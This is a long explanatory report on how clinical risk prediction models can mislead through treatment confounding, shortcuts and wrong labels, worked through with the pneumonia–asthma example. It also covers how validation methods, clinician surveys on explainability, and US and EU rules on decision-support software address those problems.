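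| Test | Care of patients with asthma | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random test set | all in intensive care | 6% | 6% |
| Another hospital with the same practice | all in intensive care | 6% | 6% |
| Silent trial | all in intensive care | 6% | 6% |
| Another hospital with a different practice | half in intensive care, half at home | 6% | 15.5% |
| Patients treated at home | all at home | 6% | 25% |

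The model passes the first three tests because the care hasn't changed, and it would also pass at 20 more hospitals that treat patients the same way.

Developers who want to find treatment confounding should therefore choose test hospitals that treat patients differently. *Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift* (2025) describes counterfactual prediction as a way to move a model to a population that differs from the original only in the treatment patients receive after the prediction.

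A failed test still needs interpretation, because the hospital in the fourth row might have sicker patients or measure something differently. The usual response to poor calibration is to adjust the model to local data, which would raise the prediction for asthma patients to 15.5%. That is the correct average for a hospital that treats half of its asthma patients at home, but it's too low for a patient the doctor is about to send home.

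The pneumonia researchers could have tried a version of this test by comparing hospitals in their own data. But the average hospital contributed only about 180 patients and 20 deaths, so they would have had to group hospitals with similar practices, and they had no variable for intensive care to group them by.

External validation is better at finding shortcuts, provided the shortcut doesn't work at the new hospital. For example, having learned to recognise two hospitals doesn't help a network at a third. External validation is poor at finding wrong labels, because the new hospital usually records the same label with the same fault.

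### Removing later data

Some predictors appear in the record only because a clinician has already acted. Developers remove them by choosing when staff will use the prediction and deleting everything recorded after that point. They also have to consider earlier orders, which may reveal what staff already suspect. This kind of cut-off exposed the weakness of the original Epic sepsis model.

The asthma model passes this test too. Patients usually know they have asthma long before they catch pneumonia, so the entry is available when the doctor decides. The treatment affects the label, and removing predictors recorded after the decision does not change the label.

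The test would have pointed to a different problem with the real pneumonia data, because the worst readings from the first 48 hours may have been taken after the doctor's decision.

### Negative controls

A negative control is an input that should carry no information about the outcome. Developers run the model on that input alone, or train a new model on it, and expect an AUC close to 0.5. For X-rays, they can black out the lungs and keep the borders. For patient records, they can keep only administrative fields, such as the record number. A higher AUC means the data contain a shortcut.

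The test that gave GPT-5 image questions without the images followed the same logic.

It can be hard to find an input with no medically useful information. An X-ray with the lungs blacked out still shows bones, which give some indication of the patient's age, a valid predictor of many diseases. The hour of a blood test might also seem uninformative to someone who didn't know when doctors order tests.

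Negative controls would not expose the asthma error, because a patient's history of asthma is real medical information. A model trained only on record numbers would presumably score about 0.5, which might falsely reassure the developers.

A different kind of control could help explain the pattern: developers could check whether asthma also predicts something that hospital care can't have changed, such as the first blood oxygen reading on arrival. If patients with asthma already looked healthier at that point, intensive care would not fully explain their lower death rate. The 1990s data are unsuitable for this check because a worst reading from the first 48 hours may already reflect treatment.

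### Estimating untreated risk

To estimate untreated risk, developers need records of patients who faced the same decision but received different care. They specify the decision, emulate a trial, adjust for how doctors chose treatments, and check that the groups overlap.

The decision has to be defined precisely. For pneumonia, it might be whether to admit an adult once the first test results are back or send the patient home with antibiotics. The outcome would be death within 30 days, in or out of hospital. "Untreated" could mean that a patient at home receives antibiotics and visits from a nurse, antibiotics alone, or nothing. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) distinguishes the risk if a patient is "untreated" from the risk under a strategy of "do nothing", and the two need different calculations.

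Emulating a trial means writing the protocol for the experiment that researchers would ideally run, then following it as closely as the existing records allow. They select the patients who would have been eligible, place each one in the group that matches the doctor's decision, and count deaths from the moment of that decision. If they instead sorted patients by where they died, a patient who went home, deteriorated and died in hospital two days later would count against the hospital, and home would look safer than it is.

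Doctors don't choose at random which patients to send home, and the next step deals with that. The invented numbers below describe 1,000 patients with asthma at hospitals that send some of them home.

| Pneumonia | Patients | Sent home | Deaths at home | Admitted | Deaths after admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 600 | 300 | 6 (2%) | 300 | 3 (1%) |
| Severe | 400 | 40 | 12 (30%) | 360 | 36 (10%) |
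| All | 1,000 | 340 | 18 (5.3%) | 660 | 39 (5.9%) |

Home is more dangerous than hospital in every row except the bottom one. The bottom row misleadingly makes home look slightly safer because doctors mostly sent home the mild cases.

An outcome model, also called g-computation, is one way to correct this. *How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference* describes it as a link between prediction and causal inference. The developers include the place of treatment as a predictor and calculate each patient's risk twice, once for home and once for hospital. If all 1,000 patients went home, 2% of the 600 and 30% of the 400 would die, a total of 132 deaths, compared with 46 if doctors admitted everyone.

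The alternative is to weight each patient by one divided by the probability of the care that patient received. Half of the mild patients went home, so each of those 300 counts twice. A tenth of the severe patients went home, so each of those 40 counts ten times. The weighted group represents 600 mild and 400 severe patients, and its deaths again come to 2 × 6 + 10 × 12 = 132, or 13.2%.

The same weights can also test an existing model. An ordinary model trained on these records would give the mild patients a 1.5% risk and the severe ones 12%. Those risks add up to 57 deaths, the number recorded, so the model looks calibrated. When the developers compare its predictions with the weighted patients who went home, it still predicts 57 deaths, but the weighted total is 132.

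*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* uses another method for drugs that people start during follow-up. For someone who began taking statins, the researchers adjust the later risk to what it would have been without them, then generate a new survival time from the adjusted risk. If statins cut the yearly risk by a quarter, a risk of 1.5% on statins becomes 2% without them. Developers can then check calibration and ranking in the usual way, but the result depends on how accurate the assumed drug effect is.

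All of these methods assume, as described earlier, that nothing important is missing from the records. If doctors sent home the severe patients who looked strongest, and nobody recorded how they looked, then 30% is too low for the severe group, and the calculation would not reveal the error.

The last step is to check for overlap, meaning that every kind of patient had some chance of getting either treatment. If doctors had sent home only 4 of the 400 severe patients, each of those four would count 100 times. One more death among them would raise the estimate for the whole group from, say, 13% to 23%. Developers can spot this problem by looking for very large weights.

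### When doctors treated everyone

The asthma example has no overlap. The probability of going home was zero, so the weight would be one divided by zero.

An outcome model is more dangerous here because it will still produce an answer. Suppose the developers add records of other pneumonia patients, for whom going home multiplied the odds of death by 1.2. A simple model would apply the same factor to patients with asthma and raise their predicted risk from 6% to 7.1%. That is below the hospital's 8% threshold, so the model would still recommend sending them home, where 25% of them would die.

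The best solution is to find hospitals where doctors did send some of these patients home. The records behind the 2005 pneumonia study are one place to look, since they included people treated at home. There would be few such patients, because doctors would mostly have sent home those at low risk. Suppose a model predicts a 1% risk of death for these patients and the true risk is 4%. Twenty patients would be too few to reveal the difference, but among 300, the model would predict 3 deaths and about 12 would occur, which is very unlikely to be chance.

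Developers can also estimate outcomes after a shift in how likely patients are to receive a treatment, rather than outcomes if nobody received it, as *Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift* does. This can help when some patients went untreated but too few to estimate untreated outcomes for everyone. It doesn't fix the asthma model, because if doctors always treated a group, multiplying the odds of treatment by any fixed number leaves that group always treated.

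Where no such records exist, experts can estimate the missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, 2026) covers 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, doctors withdrew or limited life support and the patient died, so nobody could know whether the patient would otherwise have recovered. Independent clinical experts reviewed these cases and estimated what would have happened. Shen finds that the usual measures can miss important failures among patients with uncertain outcomes, and proposes evaluating models on those patients separately.

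Here the missing knowledge covers more than half of the patients, and the model is likely to overestimate risk, whereas for asthma it underestimated it. A model that simply counts these deaths could learn that such patients are bound to die, when some died because doctors expected them to. The experts' guesses don't fully solve this, since experts may share the beliefs that led doctors to withdraw treatment. For asthma, though, even a rough guess that these patients would do much worse at home would stop the developers from trusting the 6%.

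If developers have neither records nor reliable guesses, they can report a range. Assuming that hospital care doesn't increase deaths, the risk at home for the patients with asthma is between 6% and 100%. Since the 8% threshold lies inside that range, the software should not recommend sending them home.

### Silent trials

A silent trial, in which staff can't see the model's output, requires a working connection to the hospital's records and enough time to collect outcomes. It is good at finding practical faults that a test on old records can hide, such as results that arrive too late for the prediction, missing data or an unmanageable number of alerts. It can also reveal a shortcut that has stopped working, perhaps because the hospital has bought a new scanner.

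A silent trial is safe because the model's predictions do not affect care, but for the same reason it cannot expose the asthma error. Staff continue to send patients with asthma to intensive care, 6% of them die, and the model appears to be right.

The trial would be more informative if the hospital also listed the patients the model would have sent home and counted how many received care they couldn't have had at home. In this example, the list would contain 1,000 people with asthma, all of whom went to intensive care. The count doesn't establish how many would have died without intensive care, but any doctor who saw the list would want to find that out before switching the model on.

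Silent trials don't correct wrong labels either. If the model predicts costs, a silent trial will check its predictions against costs.

### Randomised trials of care with and without the tool

A randomised trial compares what happens to patients when staff have the tool and when they don't. Hospitals can randomise doctors, as the pneumonia researchers proposed, or wards, as in the trial of sepsis alerts. If the tool harms patients overall, a large enough trial will show it, whether the cause is treatment confounding, a shortcut or a wrong label. The trial has to measure outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or disability, not just agreement with the model's label.

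If doctors always followed the asthma model's advice, 12.4% of patients would die, compared with 10.5% without the model. A trial would need about 4,400 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more if it randomised whole wards.

This assumes that one pneumonia patient in ten has asthma. If only one in 100 had it, the overall difference would shrink to 0.19 percentage points, and each group would need more than 400,000 patients. No hospital will run a trial that large. But if the researchers planned in advance to analyse patients with asthma separately, they would need only about 53 such patients in each group, because the difference between 6% and 25% is so large.

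The other methods are therefore useful even when a hospital plans a trial, which would not itself show why patients died. Researchers can use a chart of who received which treatment, or a strange term in an interpretable model, to decide which patients to analyse separately and when to stop the trial early.

Trials are also slow compared with software updates, so a hospital may want to use a newer version than the one in the trial. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) proposes using earlier trials to calculate limits on a new model's effect, with radiology as an example. It assumes, among other things, that doctors rely more on a model that performs better, so patients benefit more when its prediction is correct and are harmed more when it is wrong. An earlier version of the approach assumed that better performance always improves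 outcomes, which the paper describes as unlikely outside a narrow range of settings.

The method suits diagnosis, where a prediction about the disease is either right or wrong. It would be harder to apply to the asthma model, because a prediction of 6% is right for a patient in intensive care but wrong for the same patient at home.

### Reporting and appraisal guidelines

Researchers and hospitals can use published checklists to decide what to report and what to question. TRIPOD+AI, the reporting checklist by Collins and colleagues, has 27 main items. Researchers should report when they measured each predictor, which treatments patients received, how the analysis handled those treatments, and how the model performed in important subgroups.

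Researchers following the checklist should identify differences between the training and test data in healthcare setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors. The item doesn't mention differences in treatment, a gap that matters for external validation. Collins and colleagues also state that TRIPOD+AI is not a tool for judging quality. A paper on the asthma model could satisfy the treatment items by reporting that every patient received hospital care and that the analysis didn't adjust for it.

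*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) presents a companion tool for judging quality, designed for anyone who has to assess a model, including hospitals and regulators. The tool has 16 questions about how developers built the model and 18 about how they tested it, none of which mentions treatment.

A careful assessor could still find serious problems with the 1990s pneumonia models:

- One question is whether the predictors were available when doctors would use the model. Findings from the first 48 hours were not all available in the emergency department.
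- Another is whether information from the test patients leaked into training. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the logistic regression's candidate predictors came from an analysis of all 14,199 patients, including the test patients.
- Assessors also rate whether the patients in the data match the intended use. Here the data covered only inpatients, and the intended use was to decide who could stay at home.

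The last point comes closest to the asthma error. Moons and colleagues explain that a model can be well made for its developers' purpose and still be unsuitable for someone else's, which fits the difference between an insurer and a hospital. But an assessor who considers what kind of patients are in the data, but not how doctors treated them, could easily give a later model a good rating.

DECIDE-AI applies at a later stage. According to Collins and colleagues, it covers the early clinical evaluation of AI decision support, including safety and how people use the system. For a pneumonia tool, that would be the first small study in which doctors see its advice and might change a patient's treatment because of it. CONSORT-AI covers reports of full clinical trials.

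Recent field-specific articles address treatment more directly than the general checklists do. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* calls it the "least desirable" approach to build a model that ignores treatment and hope that this does no serious damage. According to the paper, such models are acceptable for estimating risk alone, but causal understanding is essential once predictions influence treatment.

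*Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*, a 2026 review, warns that a high predicted risk doesn't show that a particular therapy will help. Researchers who want to use existing records to choose treatments should state exactly which effect they are estimating, emulate a trial, and account for why and when patients received each treatment. According to the review, a model still needs a prospective test before it guides treatment for individual patients.

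### What each method can find

| Method | Treatment confounding | Shortcuts | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping patients and treatment | Shows which groups always received treatment, but not the size of the effect | Sometimes, if patients with and without the disease come from different places | Yes, if developers trace how staff recorded each label |
| Reading every term | Yes, if an effect looks wrong to a clinician | Yes, for named variables, but not for pixels | Rarely |
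| Changing one input | Only if the response looks wrong to a clinician | Yes, if developers suspect the feature | No |
| Subgroup testing | No, while care stays the same | Yes, if developers know which groups to compare | Only with a second measure of illness |
| Random test set | No | No | No |
| External validation | Only where treatment differs | Yes, where the shortcut doesn't work | Rarely |
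| Removing later data | No | Yes, if the shortcut is a trace of what staff did | No |
| Negative controls | No | Yes, if the input is truly empty of medical information | No |
| Estimating untreated risk | Yes, with overlap and complete records | No | No |
| Silent trial | No, unless the hospital also counts treatments received | Only if the shortcut fails on live patients | No |
| Randomised trial | Detects harm if the trial is large enough or analyses the right group | Detects harm, but not its cause | Detects harm if the trial measures outcomes that matter to patients |

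## What clinicians ask for and why

The doctors and nurses who use a risk model seldom run these checks themselves. When researchers ask what they would need before relying on a model, many say they want to know how it reaches its predictions. They want this for several reasons, and an explanation of the model would address only some of them.

### Interviews before and after a tool is in use

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The intensive care staff considered an imaginary alarm that predicted an imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they hadn't been worried about, and the emergency staff considered an imaginary score that rated a patient who seemed generally well as high-risk.

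The clinicians saw an explanation mainly as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to see which measurements had driven the prediction so they could compare it with their own judgement. They also wanted to know when the model lacked important information, such as part of the patient's history. They would accept a less accurate model if they understood why it fell short. They were less interested in examples of similar past patients, because clinicians in intensive care and emergency departments don't have time to study them.

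Both scenarios involved an unexpected warning, which a clinician can check by examining the patient. The asthma model would give unexpected reassurance, and a doctor has less reason to look for an explanation when a patient's predicted risk is low. Some questions also encouraged clinicians to say yes. For example, the researchers asked whether clinicians would find it helpful to see the measurements that most influenced the model, and few people turn down extra information when it has no downside for them.

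*Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* reports similar requests from doctors, nurses and other clinicians whose health system was preparing to introduce a sepsis alert. They wanted to know how the developers had built the model and which factors went into its predictions.

Clinicians who already used a sepsis alert gave different answers. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses at a 285-bed US hospital between October 2018 and April 2019. All had used TREWS, the alert developed at Johns Hopkins, for at least six months. The interviewers asked open questions, such as what information the clinicians considered when evaluating an alert. None of the clinicians fully understood the machine learning behind TREWS, and some wrongly believed it just checked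 measurements against fixed limits, as the hospital's previous alert had done. The clinicians did not think understanding the logic behind an individual alert would change their decisions, which surprised the researchers.

TREWS did provide a simple explanation, a list of the patient's measurements with a star beside those that would change the predicted risk most if the population average replaced them. But clinicians had little time to explore such explanations. They had come to trust TREWS by watching how it behaved with different patients, hearing colleagues recommend it, reading about how it was tested and questioning the team that installed it. TREWS also waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert, so staff could check the alert at the bedside. The researchers asked clinicians what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared. The answers included evidence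 from clinical trials and the experience of dismissing an alert for a patient who turned out to have sepsis.

These interviews probably give a favourable picture of TREWS, because they covered people who had kept using it and agreed to talk about it. Some of its developers were also on the research team. Even so, the interviews show that clinicians will sometimes rely on a model they don't understand.

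Experience can also lead staff to trust a flawed model. In a hospital that sends everyone with asthma to intensive care, the asthma model's predictions of low risk would keep coming true, and staff would grow more confident in it.

Interviews can uncover clinicians' reasons, but the samples are too small to show how common each reason is. Interviews can also miss the people who make the final decisions. *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (2024) drew on interviews with seven intensive care doctors and nurses in Bristol, but staffing problems prevented any consultants, the most senior hospital doctors, from taking part.

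### Surveys of US doctors

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, ran a far larger survey in November 2024. For *Physician sentiments around the use of AI in health care* (2025), 1,183 practising doctors rated how important 21 conditions were in helping them adopt AI tools. The table shows some of the results.

| Condition | Doctors who rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 |
|---|---|
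| There is a channel for feedback if problems arise | 88% |
| The doctor's standard malpractice insurance covers the tool | 83% |
| A trusted body validates its safety and efficacy and monitors it over time | 82% |
| The doctor is not liable for the AI model's errors | 82% |
| Peer-reviewed publications demonstrate its safety and efficacy | 77% |
| The doctor understands the model's inputs and outputs ("white box" or explainable AI) | 58% |
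| Other doctors they know use it | 46% |

Explainability came 18th of the 21, but the wording makes this hard to interpret, because a doctor can know what goes into a black box and what comes out without knowing anything about the calculation in between. In the same survey, 77% of doctors gave a high usefulness rating to "clear information & references to help explain how AI decisions were made". Depending on the question, 58% or 77% of doctors appear to value explanations.

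The survey also covered every kind of AI tool, and more doctors used AI for notes and billing (21%) than for help with diagnosis (12%). A doctor may care much more about how a program estimates a patient's risk of death than about how it drafts a letter.

In January and February 2026, the AMA surveyed another 1,692 doctors for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Of those who answered the question about adoption, 88% considered validation by a trusted body important. A group of 422 doctors chose up to two kinds of evidence they look for before using an AI tool. Half chose peer-reviewed literature and 40% chose US clinical trials. Doctors also ranked seven regulatory actions that might increase their trust in AI, and clear rules on liability ranked first on average. Closer oversight of AI medical devices ranked first in 2024, but liability wasn't an option that year,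 so the change doesn't show that doctors' priorities have shifted.

Doctors may be influenced by things they say matter little to them. In the 2024 survey, colleagues' use of a tool ranked last among the 21 conditions, yet many of the clinicians Henry and colleagues interviewed said they used TREWS because a colleague or department head had endorsed it. These were different people answering different questions, but doctors may also underestimate how much they follow each other.

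A preference for explanations also doesn't show that doctors make better decisions when they get them. A survey can't test this, because it doesn't compare decisions made with and without an explanation. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who saw heat maps still did worse with a biased model than with no AI.

### What medical bodies recommend

*Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* (2025) reports that delegates of the American Medical Association (AMA) voted for a policy on explainable clinical AI in June 2025. The AMA considers a tool explainable if it gives reasons for its output that doctors and other qualified people can access, interpret and act on. The AMA wants an independent third party, such as a regulator or a medical society, to decide whether a tool meets this standard, and says a company's wish to protect intellectual property should not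 outweigh the need for an explanation.

The report behind the policy argues that, without an explanation, doctors may feel compelled to act on information whose source they don't know and whose accuracy they can't assess. However, a list of the most important predictors could meet the AMA's definition without helping doctors assess accuracy. The policy does state that explainability should not replace other ways of establishing safety and efficacy, such as randomised trials.

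At the same meeting, the American College of Radiology supported another resolution, which called for a framework requiring transparency in how models make decisions. According to Radiology Business' *ACR pushes for better explainability of how AI algorithms work* (2025), delegates did not adopt it because the AMA already had policies on AI.

AMA delegates returned to the subject in June 2026, a year after the first policy, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). The AMA now plans to work with regulators, developers and specialist societies on standards for evidence, validation and explainability in clinical decision support, so it still has to work out what a good explanation would be.

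The World Medical Association (WMA) adopted a more flexible position in October 2025. It says the required level of explainability should generally depend on the clinical risk and on how independently the system acts. It doesn't rule out black-box models for life-and-death decisions, but it wants extra safeguards and oversight when a full explanation isn't possible. It also calls for real-world evidence that a system performs consistently and is clinically effective before hospitals adopt it widely.

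### Four reasons for wanting an explanation

Clinicians want to spot errors that affect the patient in front of them. An explanation can help if it draws attention to a fact the doctor can check. Suppose a model predicts a high risk of death for a patient mainly because of a very low blood pressure reading. A doctor who sees that reading listed as the main reason might repeat the measurement and find that the cuff had slipped. The asthma error is harder to catch this way, because the patient really does have asthma.

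Clinicians also want to know when a model doesn't apply. One emergency doctor who spoke to Henry and colleagues would want to know which patients the developers had used to build and test the model, and whether those patients resembled the doctor's own. A description of the data would answer this better than an explanation of any single prediction. For the pneumonia models, the most useful fact to include would have been that every patient in the data had been in hospital. A doctor who read that would have had good reason not to use the models to send people home, even without seeing any of their terms.

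Patients and colleagues ask doctors for reasons, so explanations seem best suited to justifying decisions. Even so, a doctor could accurately report that asthma had lowered a patient's predicted risk and leave the patient with the dangerous impression that asthma was protective. A patient deciding whether to go home needs evidence about how similar people fare at home and in hospital. The WMA wants patients to have understandable explanations of how AI contributes to their care. Where full technical understanding is impractical, it accepts that patients may instead place justified trust in their doctors, hospitals and regulators.

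Doctors may also need to justify or challenge payment decisions. The AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* describes health plans using black-box tools to deny, reduce or end coverage. An explanation could help a doctor contest a refusal by showing, for example, that the tool relied on an outdated guideline.

Finally, doctors worry about liability. The WMA holds that final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment must always lie with the doctor, although it wants developers and healthcare organisations to share legal liability in proportion to their roles. People who must answer for a decision want to see what it was based on. An explanation in the patient's record might help a doctor show that following the model was reasonable, but it might also hurt the doctor's case. If the screen had listed asthma as a reason for the low risk, a lawyer could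 ask why the doctor hadn't questioned it.

An explanation doesn't determine who pays for a mistake, which depends on the law, contracts and insurance. It also doesn't show that following the model was good for patients. A doctor with trial evidence that the tool improved outcomes would have a stronger medical justification for using it than a doctor who has only a list of predictors.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

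Some ethicists think medicine should not insist on explanations, because patients can benefit from a treatment that nobody fully understands. They point out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for decades although its mechanism remains uncertain.

A convincing explanation can harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong, but by then many women had undergone more extensive surgery than they needed.

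An engineer can justify the design of a bridge by calculating the loads on it, because engineers understand the relevant causes well. Doctors often don't understand a disease that well, and an experienced doctor's own judgement can be as hard to explain as a neural network's output. If a black-box model detects more disease than a readable one, choosing the readable one means that more patients go undiagnosed. On this view, hospitals should choose between models by testing them, and use each model only for the task on which it passed.

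The same argument applies to the asthma model, whose forecast was correct but a poor basis for deciding whom to send home. The proposed remedy is to validate the model for the exact decision it will guide, including in prospective trials that measure outcomes that matter to patients.

### Testing a prediction or a decision

The comparison with drugs depends on what kind of test the model has passed. In a lithium trial, researchers compare patients who take the drug with patients who don't. The researchers can learn whether prescribing lithium helps without knowing how it works, because the trial tests prescribing directly.

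An accuracy study of a risk model doesn't test the decisions doctors make with it, which is why the asthma model could do well in such a study. The equivalent of the lithium trial would compare patients whose doctors used the model with patients whose doctors didn't.

The argument from aspirin and lithium is therefore sound for models that have passed a trial of this kind, but a high AUC isn't enough. The argument's supporters ask for such trials, so they could accept this reply. But hospitals often have only accuracy studies, as with most of the sepsis alerts described earlier.

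The argument also depends on a readable model being less accurate. That may be true for X-rays, but in the 2015 pneumonia comparison the readable model was the most accurate of the five. When a readable model is no less accurate, patients lose nothing by its use, and experts get a chance to find a suspicious term.

Another reply is that a model helps patients only if doctors act on it sensibly, so the more accurate model may not be the more useful one. Suppose 100 patients need urgent treatment. A black-box model flags 90 of them, but doctors distrust it and act on only half of its alerts, so 45 patients get treatment. A readable model flags 80, and doctors act on 70% of its alerts, so 56 patients get treatment. Doctors may not respond this way, though, and the interviews about TREWS suggest that they can come to trust an alert without understanding it. A trial comparing the two models in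 use would measure the combined effect of accuracy and doctors' responses by counting how many patients recovered under each model.

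## What regulators require

In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, a company can often sell a risk model to hospitals without running a trial of that kind. It can also sell a model that nobody can interpret. The rules mostly require the company to describe the model's data and performance, and some also call for explanations of individual outputs.

We can test these rules on an invented triage tool that estimates the risk of death for patients with pneumonia and advises doctors on who doesn't need intensive care. Its developers trained it on data from the hospital in the earlier examples, where every patient with asthma goes to intensive care and 6% of them die. Suppose 25% of them would die on an ordinary ward. The tool advises against intensive care for anyone with a predicted risk below 8%, including everyone with asthma.

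### The American test of independent review

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the US Congress decided that some clinical decision support is not a medical device, which frees its makers from the FDA's device rules. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets the four conditions that such software has to meet:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
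- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
- It enables the professional to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The last condition is explicitly meant to ensure that professionals use their own judgement. Software that doesn't meet it can still be sold, but the FDA regulates it as a device and may require clearance or approval first. A black-box model can therefore reach American hospitals. A good explanation helps a company avoid FDA review, but the law doesn't require one for software to pass that review.

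The guidance, which is not binding, recommends that a company seeking to meet the fourth condition describe in plain language the intended patients, the inputs, the general method, the data behind the model and the results of validation studies. This applies even if the software is complex or its formula is secret. The output should also show problems with the individual patient's data, such as missing values.

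In one FDA example, software trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It fails the fourth condition because the company doesn't properly disclose the inputs, gives too little detail about the training and test data, and doesn't show which variables most influenced the recommendation. The FDA therefore expects some explanation of individual outputs, though a list of the main variables might be enough. For a patient with asthma, the triage tool's list would correctly include asthma as a reason for the low predicted risk.

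### Time-critical decisions

The triage tool would fail the fourth condition however well its maker explained it, because the FDA excludes software for urgent decisions. Professionals making such decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA also warns that people who have to act quickly are more prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion.

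The earlier version, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), excluded the same software under the third condition. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) explains that the FDA thought such software was more likely to replace a professional's judgement than to support it. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Final Guidance* (2022), the 2022 version also excluded any software that gives a risk score for a disease.

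The FDA relaxed its position on risk scores in January 2026. It still expects software to offer options instead of a single directive, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental move towards deregulation.

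The guidance doesn't define "time-critical", so companies have to work out the limit from examples:

| What the software does | FDA's position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Does not intend to enforce the device rules |
| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | Regulates it as a device |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Does not intend to enforce the device rules |
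| Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care | Regulates it as a device |
| Raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke | Regulates it as a device |
| Advises whether to transfer a patient to a major stroke centre | Regulates it as a device |
| Lists guideline-based tests and treatments for adults with pneumonia symptoms | Not a device, if it also meets the fourth condition |

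The triage tool most closely resembles the stroke software, since both advise on whether an acutely ill patient needs more specialised care. The pneumonia models of the 1990s are harder to classify. A doctor deciding whether to admit a pneumonia patient may have several hours, so a company could argue that the decision isn't time-critical. If the FDA agreed, and the model met the other conditions, the company could sell it without FDA review even if it contained the asthma error.

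The lung transplant example has a similar weakness. The software estimates the risk of death after a transplant, but a patient deciding whether to have one also needs to know the risk without it. The FDA describes the software as using published clinical evidence and doesn't mention that comparison.

### FDA review of AI devices

Once software counts as a device, its maker needs evidence that it is safe and effective for its intended use. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA recommends that companies describe where their training and test data came from, how they established the correct answers, and how well the device performs in important groups of patients. The FDA also suggests giving users some of this information in a model card, a short standard description of a model, but the draft does not call for the model to be interpretable.

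Regulators require varying amounts of clinical evidence. Many devices reach the American market after the company shows they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, often without a new clinical trial. A company could use this route by comparing its triage tool's accuracy with that of an older tool, but both tools could contain the same error.

Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* reports that in January 2026 the FDA also withdrew its guidance on adopting international principles for the clinical evaluation of medical software. The decision support guidance that the FDA issued later that month still lists the international document among its existing policies, so that document's status is unclear.

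### Model cards in health-record software

A separate federal rule from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) required companies to disclose information about predictive tools, whether or not the tools were medical devices. ONC certifies health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare payment programme. In 2024, 99% of hospitals reported having certified software, according to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

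ONC adopted the rule in 2023. Healthcare Dive reported at the time that it would let users see a tool's value, how to use it, its known risks or inappropriate uses, and how the company maintained it. According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), the requirement covered predictive tools that companies supplied as part of certified software. It was meant for tools like Epic's sepsis model.

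In December 2025, ONC proposed to remove the requirement, and it published its final decision on 28 October 2026. It had planned to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria but removed only 14. It still abolished the model card and the requirement for companies to manage the risks of predictive tools. Both changes take effect on 28 December 2026. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC justified the proposal by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

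National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) points out that developers may still have duties under FDA rules, nondiscrimination laws and contracts with hospitals. But a hospital can no longer rely on certification to learn how a developer trained a predictive tool.

The model card would have helped with the triage tool only if the tool's maker already knew about the error. A company that didn't understand treatment confounding would have reported good accuracy without listing "deciding who can do without intensive care" as an inappropriate use.

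### The European device rules

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation applies to most software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients. The maker must provide clinical evidence that the device is safe, performs as intended and has benefits that outweigh its risks, along with instructions that describe its purpose, performance and remaining risks. The regulation does not require an interpretable model or an explanation of each output.

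The requirements become stricter as the possible harm increases. Software belongs in class III, the highest, if it informs decisions that could cause death or an irreversible decline in health. The triage tool seems to fit that description, although its maker might argue for a lower class because doctors make the final decision. The maker of a class III device normally has to run a clinical investigation, which is a study of the device in people. Some devices are exempt, such as some modified versions of a device the company already sells.

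A clinical investigation could expose the asthma error, but it doesn't have to be a randomised trial. A silent trial, in which doctors don't see the tool's advice, would miss the error. If doctors saw the advice and followed it, about 12 of every 50 patients with asthma would die instead of three. The investigators would probably notice, but only after patients had died.

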